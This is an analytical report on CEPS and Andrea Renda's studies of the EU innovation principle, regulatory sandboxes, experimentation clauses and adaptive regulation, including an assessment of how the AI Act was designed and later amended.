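# CEPS on regulatory sandboxes and experimental regulation of artificial intelligence

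## CEPS, Andrea Renda and the innovation principle

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) is a think tank in Brussels that studies European Union policy, often under contract to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. Its director of research, Andrea Renda, has written for more than a decade about how regulation affects innovation. He argues that well-designed rules can help new technology develop, and that regulators facing fast-moving technology should test rules before making them permanent. This approach is called experimental regulation. One form is the regulatory sandbox, in which firms test an innovation for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires member states to provide sandboxes for artificial intelligence.

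Renda and CEPS both helped prepare that Act. The Commission appointed Renda to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, and the College of Europe, where he teaches, reports that he attended the group's meeting in Helsinki in October 2018. The group wrote ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, followed by 33 policy recommendations. The Commission calls the group's work central to its own approach to AI. CEPS then joined two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to write the external study supporting the AI Act's impact assessment, in which the Commission compares policy options before it proposes a law. Renda led the project, published as Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. According to CEPS, the study compares national AI policies, analyses the public consultation (including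 more than 400 position papers) and estimates costs.

The Commission published its impact assessment in April 2021. Five years later, in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell’Aquila and colleagues, 2026), CEPS examined how well the Commission had considered innovation when it drafted the Act, which CEPS had helped prepare.

### From a letter to a tool

The innovation principle is the idea that EU institutions should consider effects on research and innovation whenever they prepare, apply or review rules. Renda and Simonelli (2019), in *Study supporting the interim evaluation of the innovation principle*, trace it to a letter that the chief executives of 12 multinational companies sent to the presidents of the three main EU institutions in October 2013. A second letter, with 22 signatures, followed in 2014 after Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission took office.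 The executives wanted the institutions to assess and address every proposal's impact on innovation. They also complained that a balanced approach to risk was giving way to "a simple reliance on the precautionary principle", the principle in the EU treaties that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm.

The Commission took up the request but changed its meaning. Its 2015 staff working document, *Better Regulation for Innovation-Driven Investment*, treated regulation as a way for governments to repair market failures and fill gaps in the conditions innovators need. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, backed the principle in May 2016. By then the Commission was adding the idea to its Better Regulation Toolbox, the handbook its staff use to prepare and evaluate laws. The chapter was first numbered 21 and is now Tool #22.

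Officials who follow Tool #22 consult innovators as well as the usual interest groups. They ask whether a proposal would tie the market to today's technology, how it would affect start-ups compared with large firms, and whether another instrument would leave more room for new products. The tool also lists ways to draft the law. Legislators can prescribe a result and leave the method open, or give a rule an expiry date (a sunset clause). They can also add an experimentation clause, which lets authorities permit tests, often under temporary exemptions from ordinary rules. The Commission's innovation principle also includes foresight and "innovation deals", which are voluntary agreements in which innovators and public authorities look for EU rules that hinder a new product.

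None of this is binding, and Commission departments mostly ignore Tool #22, at least in their written impact assessments. Of the 219 assessments from 2020 to 2025 that Renda and colleagues examined, only one cites the tool. It is the assessment for the AI Act, a file CEPS had itself worked on. Two others mention the innovation principle by name.

Officials can follow a handbook's advice without citing it, so the team also checked whether the assessments analysed effects on research and innovation. It found that 40 of them, or 18%, did so explicitly. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission body that checks the quality of impact assessments, had reported 35% for 2017 and 2018. Renda and colleagues call this a decrease, but the comparison is weak because the two bodies counted in different ways. The team also cites a count by the European Parliament's research service, which covered 143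 assessments from 2019 to 2024. It found that 24 assessed economic innovation impacts and another 33 did so partially, which together make 40%. Whether attention to innovation has fallen therefore depends on how much analysis an assessment must contain to be counted.

### The argument from design

The reasoning behind the Commission's version of the principle comes largely from Pelkmans and Renda (2014), in *Does EU regulation hinder or stimulate innovation?*. This is the short form of *How Can EU Legislation Enable and/or Disable Innovation*, a study the two men wrote for the Commission's research department, and the original toolbox chapter cites that study as a reference. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

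1. Firms innovate when they expect the gains to exceed the costs, and regulation changes both.
2. A rule can therefore prompt innovation as well as prevent it.
3. Which of these happens depends mostly on the rule's design: how strict it is, when it takes effect, how much freedom it leaves, how predictable it is and how much paperwork comes with it.
4. So when a rule harms innovation, the remedy is to design it better. Having fewer rules will not reliably do the job.

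The evidence that strict rules can prompt innovation is mostly historical. In 1970 the US Clean Air Act required a 90% cut in exhaust emissions within four to five years. Carmakers didn't have the technology to do this and missed the deadline, but the pressure led to the catalytic converter in 1975 and the three-way catalyst in 1981. Total emissions of the main pollutants fell between 1975 and 1985, even though Americans drove 34% further.

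A weak rule can miss the chance to spur innovation. In 1972, the US workplace safety agency set a limit on asbestos dust that factories could meet with equipment already on sale. Pelkmans and Renda follow the environmental policy scholar Nicholas Ashford in arguing that a limit twenty times lower would have pushed the industry to develop substitutes. Rules can also be too strict. The EU once planned a second phase of car safety tests to protect pedestrians, but the industry showed that the requirements were not feasible, and legislators replaced them with a different mix of measures.

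Timing can also help or hinder innovation. A short deadline makes compliance ruinously expensive, a long one removes the pressure to innovate, and a technical standard set too early can lock a whole market into a poor technology. Even uncertainty can help, because firms that expect a rule sometimes start looking for alternatives before it arrives. The pair are more definite about flexibility. They hold that rules that state a required result generally do more for innovation than rules that prescribe a technique, and that lower administrative costs also help. They therefore recommended that every impact assessment include a check on innovation under the headings of strictness, timing, flexibility and certainty.

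The first three steps are hard to dispute, and they refute the claim that less regulation always means more innovation. The last step, preferring redesign to repeal, also requires that regulators can find roughly the right strictness and timing in advance, or can at least correct their mistakes easily. Pelkmans and Renda themselves say that the effect of a rule is "an empirical, case-by-case question", and their successes and failures are easiest to tell apart afterwards. A legislator in 1970 could not have known that the catalytic converter was five years away. A regulator who cannot know the right strictness and timing beforehand might learn them from an experiment.

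A recent review for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, another Brussels think tank, partly supports the premise. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) sort the evidence by three versions of a hypothesis about environmental rules that the economist Michael Porter proposed in 1991. There is reasonable support for the narrow version, that regulation changes the direction of innovation, and for the weak version, that it triggers some innovation that would not otherwise happen. Economists still dispute the strong version, that regulation can raise a firm's overall productivity, though some meta-analyses are favourable.

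Digital rules look less encouraging than environmental ones. Renda and Simonelli name data protection law as a good example of regulation that steers innovation towards what society needs. But Meyers and de Streel report that the EU's data protection regulation did not produce the thriving European privacy technology industry that lawmakers wanted, and they cite research suggesting that it shifted firms from radical innovation to small improvements. Amazon, Booking.com and Microsoft supported their project, as did national regulators, so it too has interested backers. Still, their conclusion is close to Renda's. They reject both general deregulation and the idea that regulation inherently drives innovation.

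### The quarrel over precaution

Consumer and environmental groups' objections to the innovation principle became public in 2018, when the phrase appeared in the draft law for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called it a trap that could let makers of risky products get around safety rules. BEUC's *When Innovation Means Progress* (2019) makes the more detailed case against it on behalf of Europe's consumer organisations.

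BEUC argues that the principle is unnecessary because impact assessments already cover innovation alongside effects on consumers and the environment. It concludes that the principle's real function must be to counterbalance precaution, which has a basis in the treaties that the innovation principle lacks. BEUC thinks this balance would be lopsided, because companies profit early from a new product, while harm to health or nature may appear years later and fall on other people. It adds that there is no robust method for weighing the profits against the harm. BEUC also says that how much risk to accept is a democratic choice, which officials might close off if they applied an innovation test before the public had seen the options. Finally, it denies that precaution holds innovation back, noting that chemical companies filed more patents for substitutes as the law on phthalates, a group of plastic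 additives, grew stricter.

That last argument applies Renda's own premise to precautionary rules. BEUC says outright that properly designed regulation can foster innovation. The two sides agree to a surprising extent on the economics, but disagree about whether a separate principle is needed and whom it would serve.

Renda and Simonelli reply that critics have mistaken the Commission's principle for the one in the industry letters. They found no sign of an anti-regulatory purpose in the documents they reviewed, and Commission officials told them it had none. They say precaution and innovation can coexist because an innovation check is part of an assessment that must also weigh social and environmental effects. They accept that the principle has no clear legal basis and no agreed definition, and they urged the Commission to state officially that it is neither deregulatory nor incompatible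 with precaution.

This is a plausible account of what the Commission intended, though officials may not examine their own motives very critically. It is a weaker guarantee of how people will use the principle. Renda and Simonelli say that their case studies confirm that the two principles can coexist. One of these concerned an innovation deal on a waste-water treatment that leaves nitrogen and phosphorus in the water, so that farmers can irrigate and fertilise at the same time. Plants using it could not get permits in areas already overloaded with nutrients. After 18 months the participants had a report but no change in the law, because the obstacles they had identified were there to protect health and the environment. The protection held, but nutrient pollution is a known harm and the precautionary principle is about harms that science has not yet settled, so the case does not test the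 point in dispute.

Renda's earlier work also gives the critics some reason for suspicion. Pelkmans and Renda describe precaution as the "respectable route" by which opponents restrict new products with little hard evidence, and they say that EU limits on genetically modified crops bring European society no benefit. They criticise REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, almost as strongly. It makes producers test both old and new substances over an 11-year programme, which they say takes money and laboratory time away from research.

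BEUC uses the same regulation, REACH, as an example of good design. Earlier law required data only for newer chemicals, which gave companies little reason to replace old and possibly toxic ones. REACH ended that bias while requiring less data on substances made in small volumes. BEUC cites Commission figures that put the direct costs at €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion, against estimated benefits of €100 billion over 25 to 30 years. Pelkmans and Renda agree that the old law was biased against new substances, but their complaint is about research that never took place, which a figure for direct costs would not include. "Better design" can thus mean lighter precautionary rules to one reader and REACH to another.

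### How CEPS studied the principle

For their small, early study in 2019, Renda and Simonelli reviewed documents, held 11 interviews with officials, business, civil society and participants in innovation deals, and checked ten legislative proposals from 2017 and 2018 against the steps in the toolbox. Two case studies covered the waste-water deal and a proposal on assessing new health technologies. Eight of the ten impact assessments analysed effects on innovation, mostly without quantifying them. In the health case, officials reportedly applied the tool late, to policy options they had already identified. Renda and Simonelli warn that neither the interviews nor the proposals are representative, and conclude that the principle's impact had so far been limited.

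The 2026 study covered every impact assessment the Commission published from 2020 to 2025, along with the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinions on them. The team turned the contents of Tool #22 into a list of questions and had AI systems (versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude) score each document, with 1 for clear evidence, 0.5 for partial or ambiguous evidence and 0 for none. CEPS researchers supervised the scoring and wrote nine case studies, including one on the AI Act.

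Renda and colleagues say that they used AI partly because time was short, and that the results are not a "fully accurate appraisal" because the models have trouble with context, such as what went into the baseline against which officials compare their options. Their method note gives no figure for how often human readers agreed with the models. The finding that only one document contains the words "Tool #22" is probably solid anyway, because it is easy to check. Agreement matters more for the finding that 65% to 70% of the assessments were moderately or highly relevant to innovation, because relevance is a judgement and the coding rules required scorers to choose "moderate" when in doubt.

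The Commission's research department commissioned both studies, as it had the one in 2014. It also promotes the innovation principle. It set up a task force to see that colleagues apply the principle, and it sends staff to the groups that steer impact assessments. A biography at AI World lists Renda as vice chair of the department's advisory group on the economic and societal impacts of research.

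Still, CEPS did not flatter its client about results, since both reports describe a principle that officials seldom apply. Any influence from the sponsor would more likely show in the recommendations. According to *Desk Review on the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, CEPS's project page for the 2026 study, the work was meant to supply evidence for updating Tool #22. The team's first recommendation is a dedicated Commission service to help other departments apply the principle. Its more radical proposals are to stop applying the principle law by law and have the Commission report on whole policy areas instead. BEUC would prefer to drop the principle altogether, but none of the 13 recommendations proposes this.

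## Experimentation clauses, pilots and regulatory sandboxes

EU officials use at least six names for the instruments of experimental regulation, not always consistently. To tell the instruments apart, it helps to ask whether anyone gets an exemption from existing rules, who may take part, and whether the trial tests the product, the rule, or both. The answers below mostly follow the European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023), a guidance document for regulators and innovators.

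| Instrument | Are rules waived? | Who takes part? | What is on trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentation clause | It allows authorities to waive them | Whoever the law admits | Product, rule or both |
| Pilot scheme | Sometimes | Usually volunteers from a defined group | Mainly the rule or policy |
| Test bed | Usually not | Firms and researchers | The product |
| Living lab | Rarely | Innovators, citizens and other users | The product and its effects on people |
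| Innovation deal | Never | Innovators and public authorities | Nothing; the parties discuss an existing rule |
| Regulatory sandbox | Sometimes | Firms that an authority selects | The product, and sometimes the rule |

An experimentation clause is a provision in a law, whereas the other five are activities. In 2020 the Council defined such clauses as provisions that give the authorities enforcing a law "a degree of flexibility", case by case, when new technologies, products, services or approaches are tested. The clause in the EU's 1966 directive on cereal seed lets the EU organise temporary experiments to find better alternatives to some of the directive's own provisions.

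Pilot schemes usually try out a policy on volunteers. In 2016 the Commission launched a pilot disability card, and eight countries agreed to recognise one another's cards for benefits in culture, leisure, sport and transport. Nobody needed an exemption from existing rules, since each country kept its own definition of disability and service providers could decide whether to offer cardholders benefits. The Commission evaluated the results and proposed a permanent card. Legislators adopted it in 2024, and it should be available across the EU by about 2028. Other pilots waive rules. Since March 2023 the EU has allowed financial firms temporary exemptions so that they can trade and settle securities on distributed ledgers, the kind of shared database behind cryptocurrencies.

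Test beds and living labs can both run without a regulator's involvement. A test bed is a setting for developing and trying out a product, where the questions are mostly technical. One EU-backed project installed six test beds in the food industry to see whether visual sensors and AI software could warn forklift drivers about people nearby. A living lab also involves citizens, who help to design the product as well as use it. Participants in a living lab in Limerick, Ireland, developed smart sensors to gather evidence for changing the local building and fire regulations.

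The two pilot innovation deals covered waste water and electric car batteries. Participants in the battery deal found that the law might classify batteries as waste too early, and that owners who feed power back to the grid could pay energy tax twice. They could recommend changes but had no authority to test them.

The Commission expects a regulatory sandbox to test a genuinely new product, service or business model in a controlled setting, often the real market, under a specific plan that an authority monitors. The sandbox must have safeguards for aims such as safety and consumer protection, and the authority should learn about its rules from it. Exemptions from rules are optional, but an authority needs a legal basis to grant one, usually an experimentation clause. France changed its energy regulator's mandate to allow experiments, while Italy's regulator already had wide enough powers.

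Definitions differ on whether a regulatory sandbox must include an exemption from the law. In the OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence*, participating firms get a waiver from particular legal provisions or compliance processes. *Experimental lawmaking in the EU*, by the legal scholar Ranchordas (2021), also counts schemes that only give a limited number of firms tailored guidance for a time. An exemption lets a firm do something that would otherwise break the law, while guidance helps it stay within the law. National energy sandboxes often involve exemptions, which the Joint Research Centre (2026), the Commission's in-house research service, has catalogued. The European Blockchain Sandbox, which the Commission launched in 2023 for 20 projects a year, mainly clarifies which laws apply.

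### The argument for experimenting

In 2019 Renda and Simonelli based their case for experimental regulation on what scholars call the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than legislators can update the law. A new business model may break rules written without it in mind. If regulators simply apply those rules, they shut it out of the market before the company can show that it protects users well enough. A sandbox would give the company that chance. They named financial technology, blockchain, AI and connected devices as areas where they thought this essential.

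CEPS researchers found the Commission badly prepared for experimental regulation. None of the ten legislative proposals they checked used an experimentation clause or a sunset clause. They wanted the Commission's toolbox to explain how to structure experiments, and the Commission to appoint staff to design them. They also proposed a standing group of officials and outsiders to develop a common understanding of the method.

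Taken literally, this is an argument for exemptions, because a firm whose business model breaks the rules gains little from expert advice confirming that it does. Sandboxes that offer only guidance need a different justification, namely that the rules are unclear and that firms willing to comply don't know how. That may well be true of a new and complicated law, but it is a narrower claim than Renda and Simonelli's.

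In an innovation deal, the Commission could clarify a rule but couldn't suspend it or promise to change it, and business representatives told Renda and Simonelli that this made the deals less effective. The deals were also slow. Signing the opening declaration took up to six months, and the whole process took about three months of full-time work from the outside participants and two or three from Commission officials. Renda and Simonelli worried that only established firms had the resources for this, and that negotiation would favour small improvements over disruptive ones. They proposed letting suitable applicants move on to a sandbox, where authorities could test the change in the law that the applicants wanted.

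The Commission let the deals lapse. The 2026 CEPS study recommends reviving them in a new form, in which firms could challenge an existing rule and regulators could agree to pilot a reform for a limited period. It suggests the UK's Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which gives regulators grants for experimental projects, as one possible benchmark. Changes to the main text of a law would still need the full legislative procedure. CEPS adds that someone must properly scrutinise the firms' proposals, which is sensible because the firms would be asking for relief from their own obligations.

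### How often the Commission considers it

By 2026, experimental instruments were more visible in the Commission's work but still uncommon. CEPS found that roughly 10% to 15% of the 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025 (about 22 to 33) explicitly considered experimentation clauses, pilot schemes or sandboxes, mainly in digital, financial and emerging-technology policy.

Far fewer of these documents propose a sandbox in the strict sense, where firms test a new product under a regulator's plan and the regulator uses the results to reconsider the rules. The percentage covers three different instruments, and a document can count even if officials considered an instrument but did not choose it. In a later, closer review that did not use the AI-assisted scoring, CEPS describes three files that build sandboxes into the proposed policy: the AI Act (whose sandboxes grant no exemptions from existing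 law), the reform of medicines legislation, and the Interoperable Europe Act on digital public services. CEPS presents these as key examples, so there may be others.

The proposed sandbox for medicines comes closest to the strict definition. Under the Commission's 2023 proposal, the European Medicines Agency would recommend a sandbox for a therapy that existing rules do not fit, and the Commission would set it up by a formal decision. A detailed plan would describe the products covered. The Commission could end the trial at any time to protect public health, while successful medicines could go on sale under specific conditions. The sandbox would test the rules as well as the products, and what regulators learned would inform later changes to the law. The scheme was still at an early stage in 2026, when the agency's presentation *Regulatory Sandbox* set out "initial considerations" ahead of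 a September workshop with developers.

Interoperable Europe sandboxes also have a plan and supervision, but their participants are mainly public administrations. They test ways to make digital services work across borders, for instance where several countries' laws apply at once. This is useful, but it doesn't help a start-up whose product conflicts with an old rule.

The count includes the media freedom file, although the sandboxes it considered were never created. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked the Commission to assess more carefully how effective several measures would be, including sandboxes, and officials responded by dropping the sandboxes from the proposal. Two other files mention experiments under separate initiatives. The assessment for the European Health Data Space refers to the sandboxes planned under the AI Act, and the one on emissions trading mentions a pilot scheme for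 clean steel and chemicals without examining it.

### Legal certainty and investment

Supporters of sandboxes claim that firms gain legal certainty and reach the market sooner, and that regulators learn how to improve their rules. The evidence for these claims varies widely in quality.

Sandboxes could plausibly improve legal certainty, since a firm that can ask its regulator how the law applies should be less confused. The answer is less useful if other authorities or courts don't have to follow it, because they may read the same law differently. Advice about a prototype also may not cover the finished product. Ranchordas adds that it was unclear in 2021 how experimental laws fit within EU law. Several EU acts and proposals have since explicitly provided for sandboxes, which helps. But a firm that is only unsure what the law requires may not need a sandbox, and the European Commission accepts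 that ordinary guidance and advisory services may be enough.

Investors seem to value sandboxes. Most of the evidence comes from financial technology (fintech), where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first well-known scheme in 2016. The law firm CMS's *Inside the regulatory sandbox* summarises a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper found that entering the UK sandbox improved firms' access to funding by reducing regulatory costs and narrowing the gap between what firms know about themselves and what investors know about them. The OECD also lists higher venture capital investment in fintech start-ups among the benefits of sandboxes.

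Firms choose to apply to a sandbox, and the regulator then chooses among them, usually looking for a real innovation that is nearly ready to launch. Investors would like such firms anyway, so if sandbox firms raise more money than other start-ups, selection probably explains some of the difference. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed admission would be more convincing than comparing them with fintech firms in general.

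Even if the effect is real, it could come from the regulator's seal of approval rather than the test itself. That would help the admitted firms but could hurt equally sound rivals outside the sandbox if their investors moved their money. More funding also does not show that customers got better or safer products. The fintech results support the claim that sandboxes help participants raise capital, but they do not show that sandboxes increase innovation across an economy.

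### Speed and learning

Funding is at best an indirect sign of faster market access, and there is little direct evidence. One encouraging case comes from L3Pilot, a project that tested automated cars in seven European countries. The organisers found that exemption procedures were slow and varied widely between countries. But when they wanted to drive in Hamburg, the German authorities took account of permissions already obtained in countries such as Italy and France, which made the process considerably shorter. These permissions covered only testing, and selling the cars would have required more.

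A badly run sandbox could slow firms down. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank study of fintech that confirms some benefits but warns that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh them. A small company has to write an application, agree a plan and report on its progress before it knows whether the regulator will approve of the result.

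Regulatory learning has better support, at least if officials' own accounts of what they learned count as evidence. Spain's financial sandbox, set up under a 2020 law, has had several rounds of applicants. The Bank of Spain publishes how many firms applied and how many projects reached the testing stage, and the International Monetary Fund credited the authorities with "significant learning" in a country report. CEPS considers the sandbox one of the clearest examples in the EU of a structured, repeatable process, but notes that any link to innovation remains indirect. Portugal's technological free zones are broader in scope and let firms from any sector test products in real surroundings. There is little evidence of their success beyond the existence of the framework.

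What officials learn matters more if they act on it. In 2021, while chairing the Council, Slovenia asked member states about their experiments. The results, which the European Commission published in its guidance, covered 40 existing sandboxes. Nine cases had already led to a change in regulation, five had not, and for most it was too early to tell. That is a decent early record, but it doesn't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway, because regulators often set up a trial when they are already thinking of changing a rule.

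The trials were often tiny, with a single participant in seven of the reported cases and several hundred in only one. Small trials are fine for testing whether a device works safely or a reporting form makes sense. They are much less useful for predicting the effects of changing a rule for everybody, since a few selected firms under close supervision will probably behave better than a whole industry without it.

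Some schemes hardly look like experiments. Ten of the reported cases lasted more than five years, although a sandbox is supposed to be temporary. In South Korea, a 2021 sandbox let unlicensed taxi operators keep working after one of the largest ride-hailing services left the market. That may have been a reasonable way to maintain transport, but a regulator learns little from an exemption unless someone has decided beforehand what to measure and which result would count as failure.

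The regulator may also get too close to the firms. An official who has spent a year helping a company through a trial may find it hard to declare the trial a failure. The official will hear the company's case for removing the rule, but may not hear from its customers and competitors. The Commission's advice to share the lessons with the whole market would help, provided that disappointing results are shared too.

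### Who can run a sandbox

CEPS concludes that sandboxes tend to work only if the authority in charge is highly reputed, well resourced and highly competent. The recommendation refers to "available evidence" without citing any study, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If investors treat admission to a sandbox as a seal of approval, its value depends on the regulator's reputation. Supervising a live test takes staff time, and interpreting the results takes expertise that a firm's engineers may have and the authority may lack.

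The UK's financial regulator and the Bank of Spain have long experience of supervising firms, so their success may be a poor guide to how a new office with a few employees and no record in the technology would perform. The legal scholar Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies capacity as one of the main challenges for national AI sandboxes, along with coordination and attracting firms. CEPS describes the implementation of sandboxes at EU level as challenging and still "at a rather embryonic stage", citing a then-forthcoming paper by Renda, Mifsud and Haegeman.

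CEPS reports that some countries abandoned plans for sandboxes and now rely on looser policy dialogues, in which officials talk to firms about how the rules apply. Even in finance, where the idea began, only 11 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area run a sandbox, according to *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026). The paper treats the decision whether to run one as a choice between policy instruments, and warns against using the number of sandboxes to measure how friendly a country is to innovation. It also distinguishes supervised live testing from the advisory programmes, exemptions and information hubs that are often also called sandboxes.

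A country with a small regulator may do better to hold a dialogue with firms than to run a sandbox. A dialogue is cheaper, and if the planned sandbox would have waived no rules, firms mainly lose the chance to test their products under supervision. The regulator loses more, because it cannot learn from conversation how a product behaves with real customers or whether a different rule would work.

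## Adaptive and anticipatory regulation

A sandbox gives a regulator evidence about a few products while the trial lasts. Anticipatory regulation starts earlier, before anyone has written a rule, and adaptive regulation continues after the rule applies to everyone.

In anticipatory regulation, officials look for problems that are not yet fully visible, using horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of change, and foresight, which explores several ways the future might go. They don't need a product to test. In adaptive regulation, officials plan from the start to revise a rule at set points or when it reaches set benchmarks. Because the rule binds the whole market, they learn from every firm, not just the few that volunteered for close supervision.

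Both approaches address the difficulty of timing regulation. According to the UK Government's *Closing the gap*, regulating too early can shut out new technologies, while regulating too late can strand investments or lose public trust. Many writers combine the two approaches. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (2025), for instance, groups foresight, experiments and learning together as anticipatory governance. But a government can be good at one approach and bad at the other, as when officials foresee a problem correctly but write a rule that is hard to change.

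### Foresight in the Commission's work

Renda and colleagues examined 219 impact assessments and found that 66 of them (30%) explicitly referred to foresight, horizon scanning, scenarios or "megatrends" (large long-term changes such as urbanisation). Only about 15% to 20% used these ideas to shape the baseline or the design of policy options.

Many of the references are superficial. The assessment on retail investment products uses a figure for green investment needs from the Commission's annual Strategic Foresight Report. The one on industrial emissions contains only a promise of future guidance on horizon scanning. Officials did more for the proposal on plants bred with new genomic techniques. Participants at a workshop in February 2022 identified four relevant megatrends, including resource scarcity and climate change. For the EU Talent Pool, a recruitment scheme for workers from outside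 the EU, officials drew on a foresight analysis of four economic sectors.

CEPS found no officials who wrote several scenarios and checked how each policy option would perform in them. Most baselines extended current trends without considering technological disruption, and officials almost never scanned for particular emerging technologies. CEPS still calls the uptake of foresight "very significant", which seems generous, since most of it comes from an annual report that officials can quote without changing their analysis.

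CEPS recommends that assessments consider probable, plausible and possible futures as well as the projected one. Officials could then choose a preferred future and work backwards to the policies and innovations it would require, a method called back-casting. Testing options against several futures is easier to defend than back-casting, because it shows whether an option works only if one forecast is right. Choosing a preferred future is a political decision, and BEUC's worry that officials might close off such choices before the public has seen them applies here too.

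### Renda's map of regulatory tools

Renda maps new regulatory tools, including foresight, by stage of the policy cycle. The 2026 study prints a simplified version of the map and credits it to "Renda 2025", which is missing from its reference list.

The map lists horizon scanning, foresight, stress-testing and asking the public for priorities under agenda-setting. The impact assessment stage has the most entries, including rules that prescribe outcomes, co-regulation (in which private parties help set and apply the rules), hackathons, and access to companies' data or AI systems. Sandboxes also belong to this stage, under experimental regulation. Renda lists predictive analytics for enforcement, along with software that helps firms comply or helps authorities supervise them. Language-processing software could help officials simplify laws already in force.

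Renda and colleagues say that the Commission does not use many of these tools and could gradually add them to Tool #22. The map is a helpful list of options, but it doesn't show which tools work best. Several of the tools would make existing procedures cheaper without helping a regulator notice that a rule has stopped working. The simplified version of the map also omits adaptive regulation, which the study covers in its recommendations.

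### Planned adaptive regulation

Under planned adaptive regulation, authorities decide in advance when they will review a rule and what evidence would justify changing it, rather than waiting for something to go wrong. Renda and colleagues trace the approach to the United States and mention examples from the European Medicines Agency and the Netherlands. They want guidance for Commission officials on building benchmarks and decision points into policy options.

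They also suggest guidance for cases of deep uncertainty, where nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are. Officials may then do better to choose a reversible or incremental option than one that looks best only if the future turns out as expected.

In a hypothetical case, a health ministry is considering whether to let AI systems renew repeat prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

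1. The ministry sets a benchmark. Independent doctors recheck 500 random AI renewals every month. The systems should make no more mistakes than human doctors, who get 2% of renewals wrong.
2. It fixes the review points. The first review comes after 12 months, but an error rate above 4% in any month triggers one immediately.
3. It starts with a limited, reversible option. The permission covers only blood-pressure drugs and expires after three years unless the ministry renews it. Surgeries must keep enough staff to take the work back.
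4. It revises the rule. After a year, the error rate is 1% for most patients but 5% for people who take five or more medicines. The ministry lets the systems renew more kinds of drug for the first group and requires a doctor's approval again for the second.

A sandbox with one or two suppliers might have included too few patients taking many medicines to reveal the problem. But under the adaptive rule, those patients bore the risk while the ministry was learning. Withdrawing a permission cannot undo an injury, so adaptive regulation works best where failures are mild or easy to catch early.

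### CEPS on the design of the AI Act

Renda and colleagues give the AI Act a mixed verdict on these ideas. The Commission did no foresight exercise when it began preparing the Act, although the external study that Renda led for the impact assessment made assumptions about how the AI market would grow in order to estimate costs.

The omission mattered most for general-purpose AI, models like those behind ChatGPT that people can use for many tasks. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, and officials expected at most 10% of applications on the market to be high-risk. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models and an AI Office to enforce them centrally. CEPS says this departed from the original intention not to regulate the technology itself.

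Legislators could add these rules because they were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If they had adopted the Act before then, *Adaptive regulation* argues, its structure would have been fixed before such models became commercially important. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, in 2020, so a horizon scan could have found the technology before the Commission made its proposal, though it is less clear whether officials would have recognised its importance.

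CEPS also criticises the Act's reliance on technical standards, which the European standards bodies write and firms can follow to show that they comply with the law. Renda and colleagues think the approach favours innovation but call the process "too clumsy". The European Parliament and Council have since partly conceded the point in the recitals of their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, where they accept that late standards and late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected.

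The study's broadest criticism is that the Act is too prescriptive to give firms the flexibility of general principles, but not specific enough for them to know what to do. Human oversight, for example, means something different for a self-driving car, a hospital triage system and a bank's mortgage algorithm. Any law covering all three would need more detailed guidance, so the vagueness is partly a result of having a single AI law, but the delay in producing that guidance is harder to excuse.

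### What the Commission can change by itself

Drafters can also try to avoid revision by writing a law broadly enough to cover future technology. Ojanen examines this approach in the AI Act in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*. A technology-neutral law focuses on what technologies do and avoids favouring any particular one. CEPS considers the Act's largely neutral definition of AI a strength. But general-purpose models were a problem because the proposal classified AI systems by their intended use, and a broader definition would not have solved that. *Adaptive regulation* also concludes that broad wording can cover new variations but cannot fix a framework whose basic assumptions have failed.

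Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission checks every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changing. It can add a use by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The new use must fall within one of eight listed areas, such as education or employment, and be at least as risky as uses already on the list. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act every four years, starting in 2029.

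These powers cover much of planned adaptive regulation. The Act has review points and a fairly quick way to change the list, but it lacks measurable benchmarks like the error rate in the prescription example. Officials weigh the risks under general criteria and are not obliged to act on any particular result.

Renda and colleagues overstate how much the Commission can change by amending annexes. They praise the drafters for putting the definition's details, the high-risk uses and the prohibited uses in annexes, which are easier to amend than the main text. Of the three, only the high-risk uses are listed in an annex today. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition of AI doesn't refer to an annex. The prohibitions are in Article 5 of the main text, so adding one requires new legislation.

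Legislators did that in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Spain had proposed a new prohibition while the Omnibus was already under negotiation. Belgium supported the aim but did not want the proposal to delay the rest of the amendment, according to member states' comments from early 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change was quick by EU standards, but it might have taken much longer without a suitable bill in progress.

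The Commission could not have used its delegated powers to bring general-purpose AI under the Act, because a model with countless uses is not a use within a listed area. This quick procedure therefore works for new examples of a familiar problem, but a change in the technology itself still requires legislation. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* more harshly calls the EU's approach an immune system "that can detect but not respond". It proposes modular rules and several triggers for revision. The July bans show that the EU can respond, though it had to amend the Act to introduce them.

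### Revision and legal certainty

Firms find it hard to plan around a rule that keeps changing. An OECD report discussing biotechnology investment cites evidence that unpredictable regulation, heavy burdens and slow approvals can deter investors. This evidence is not about AI or scheduled reviews. A firm that knows the review date and the benchmark can at least prepare for a change.

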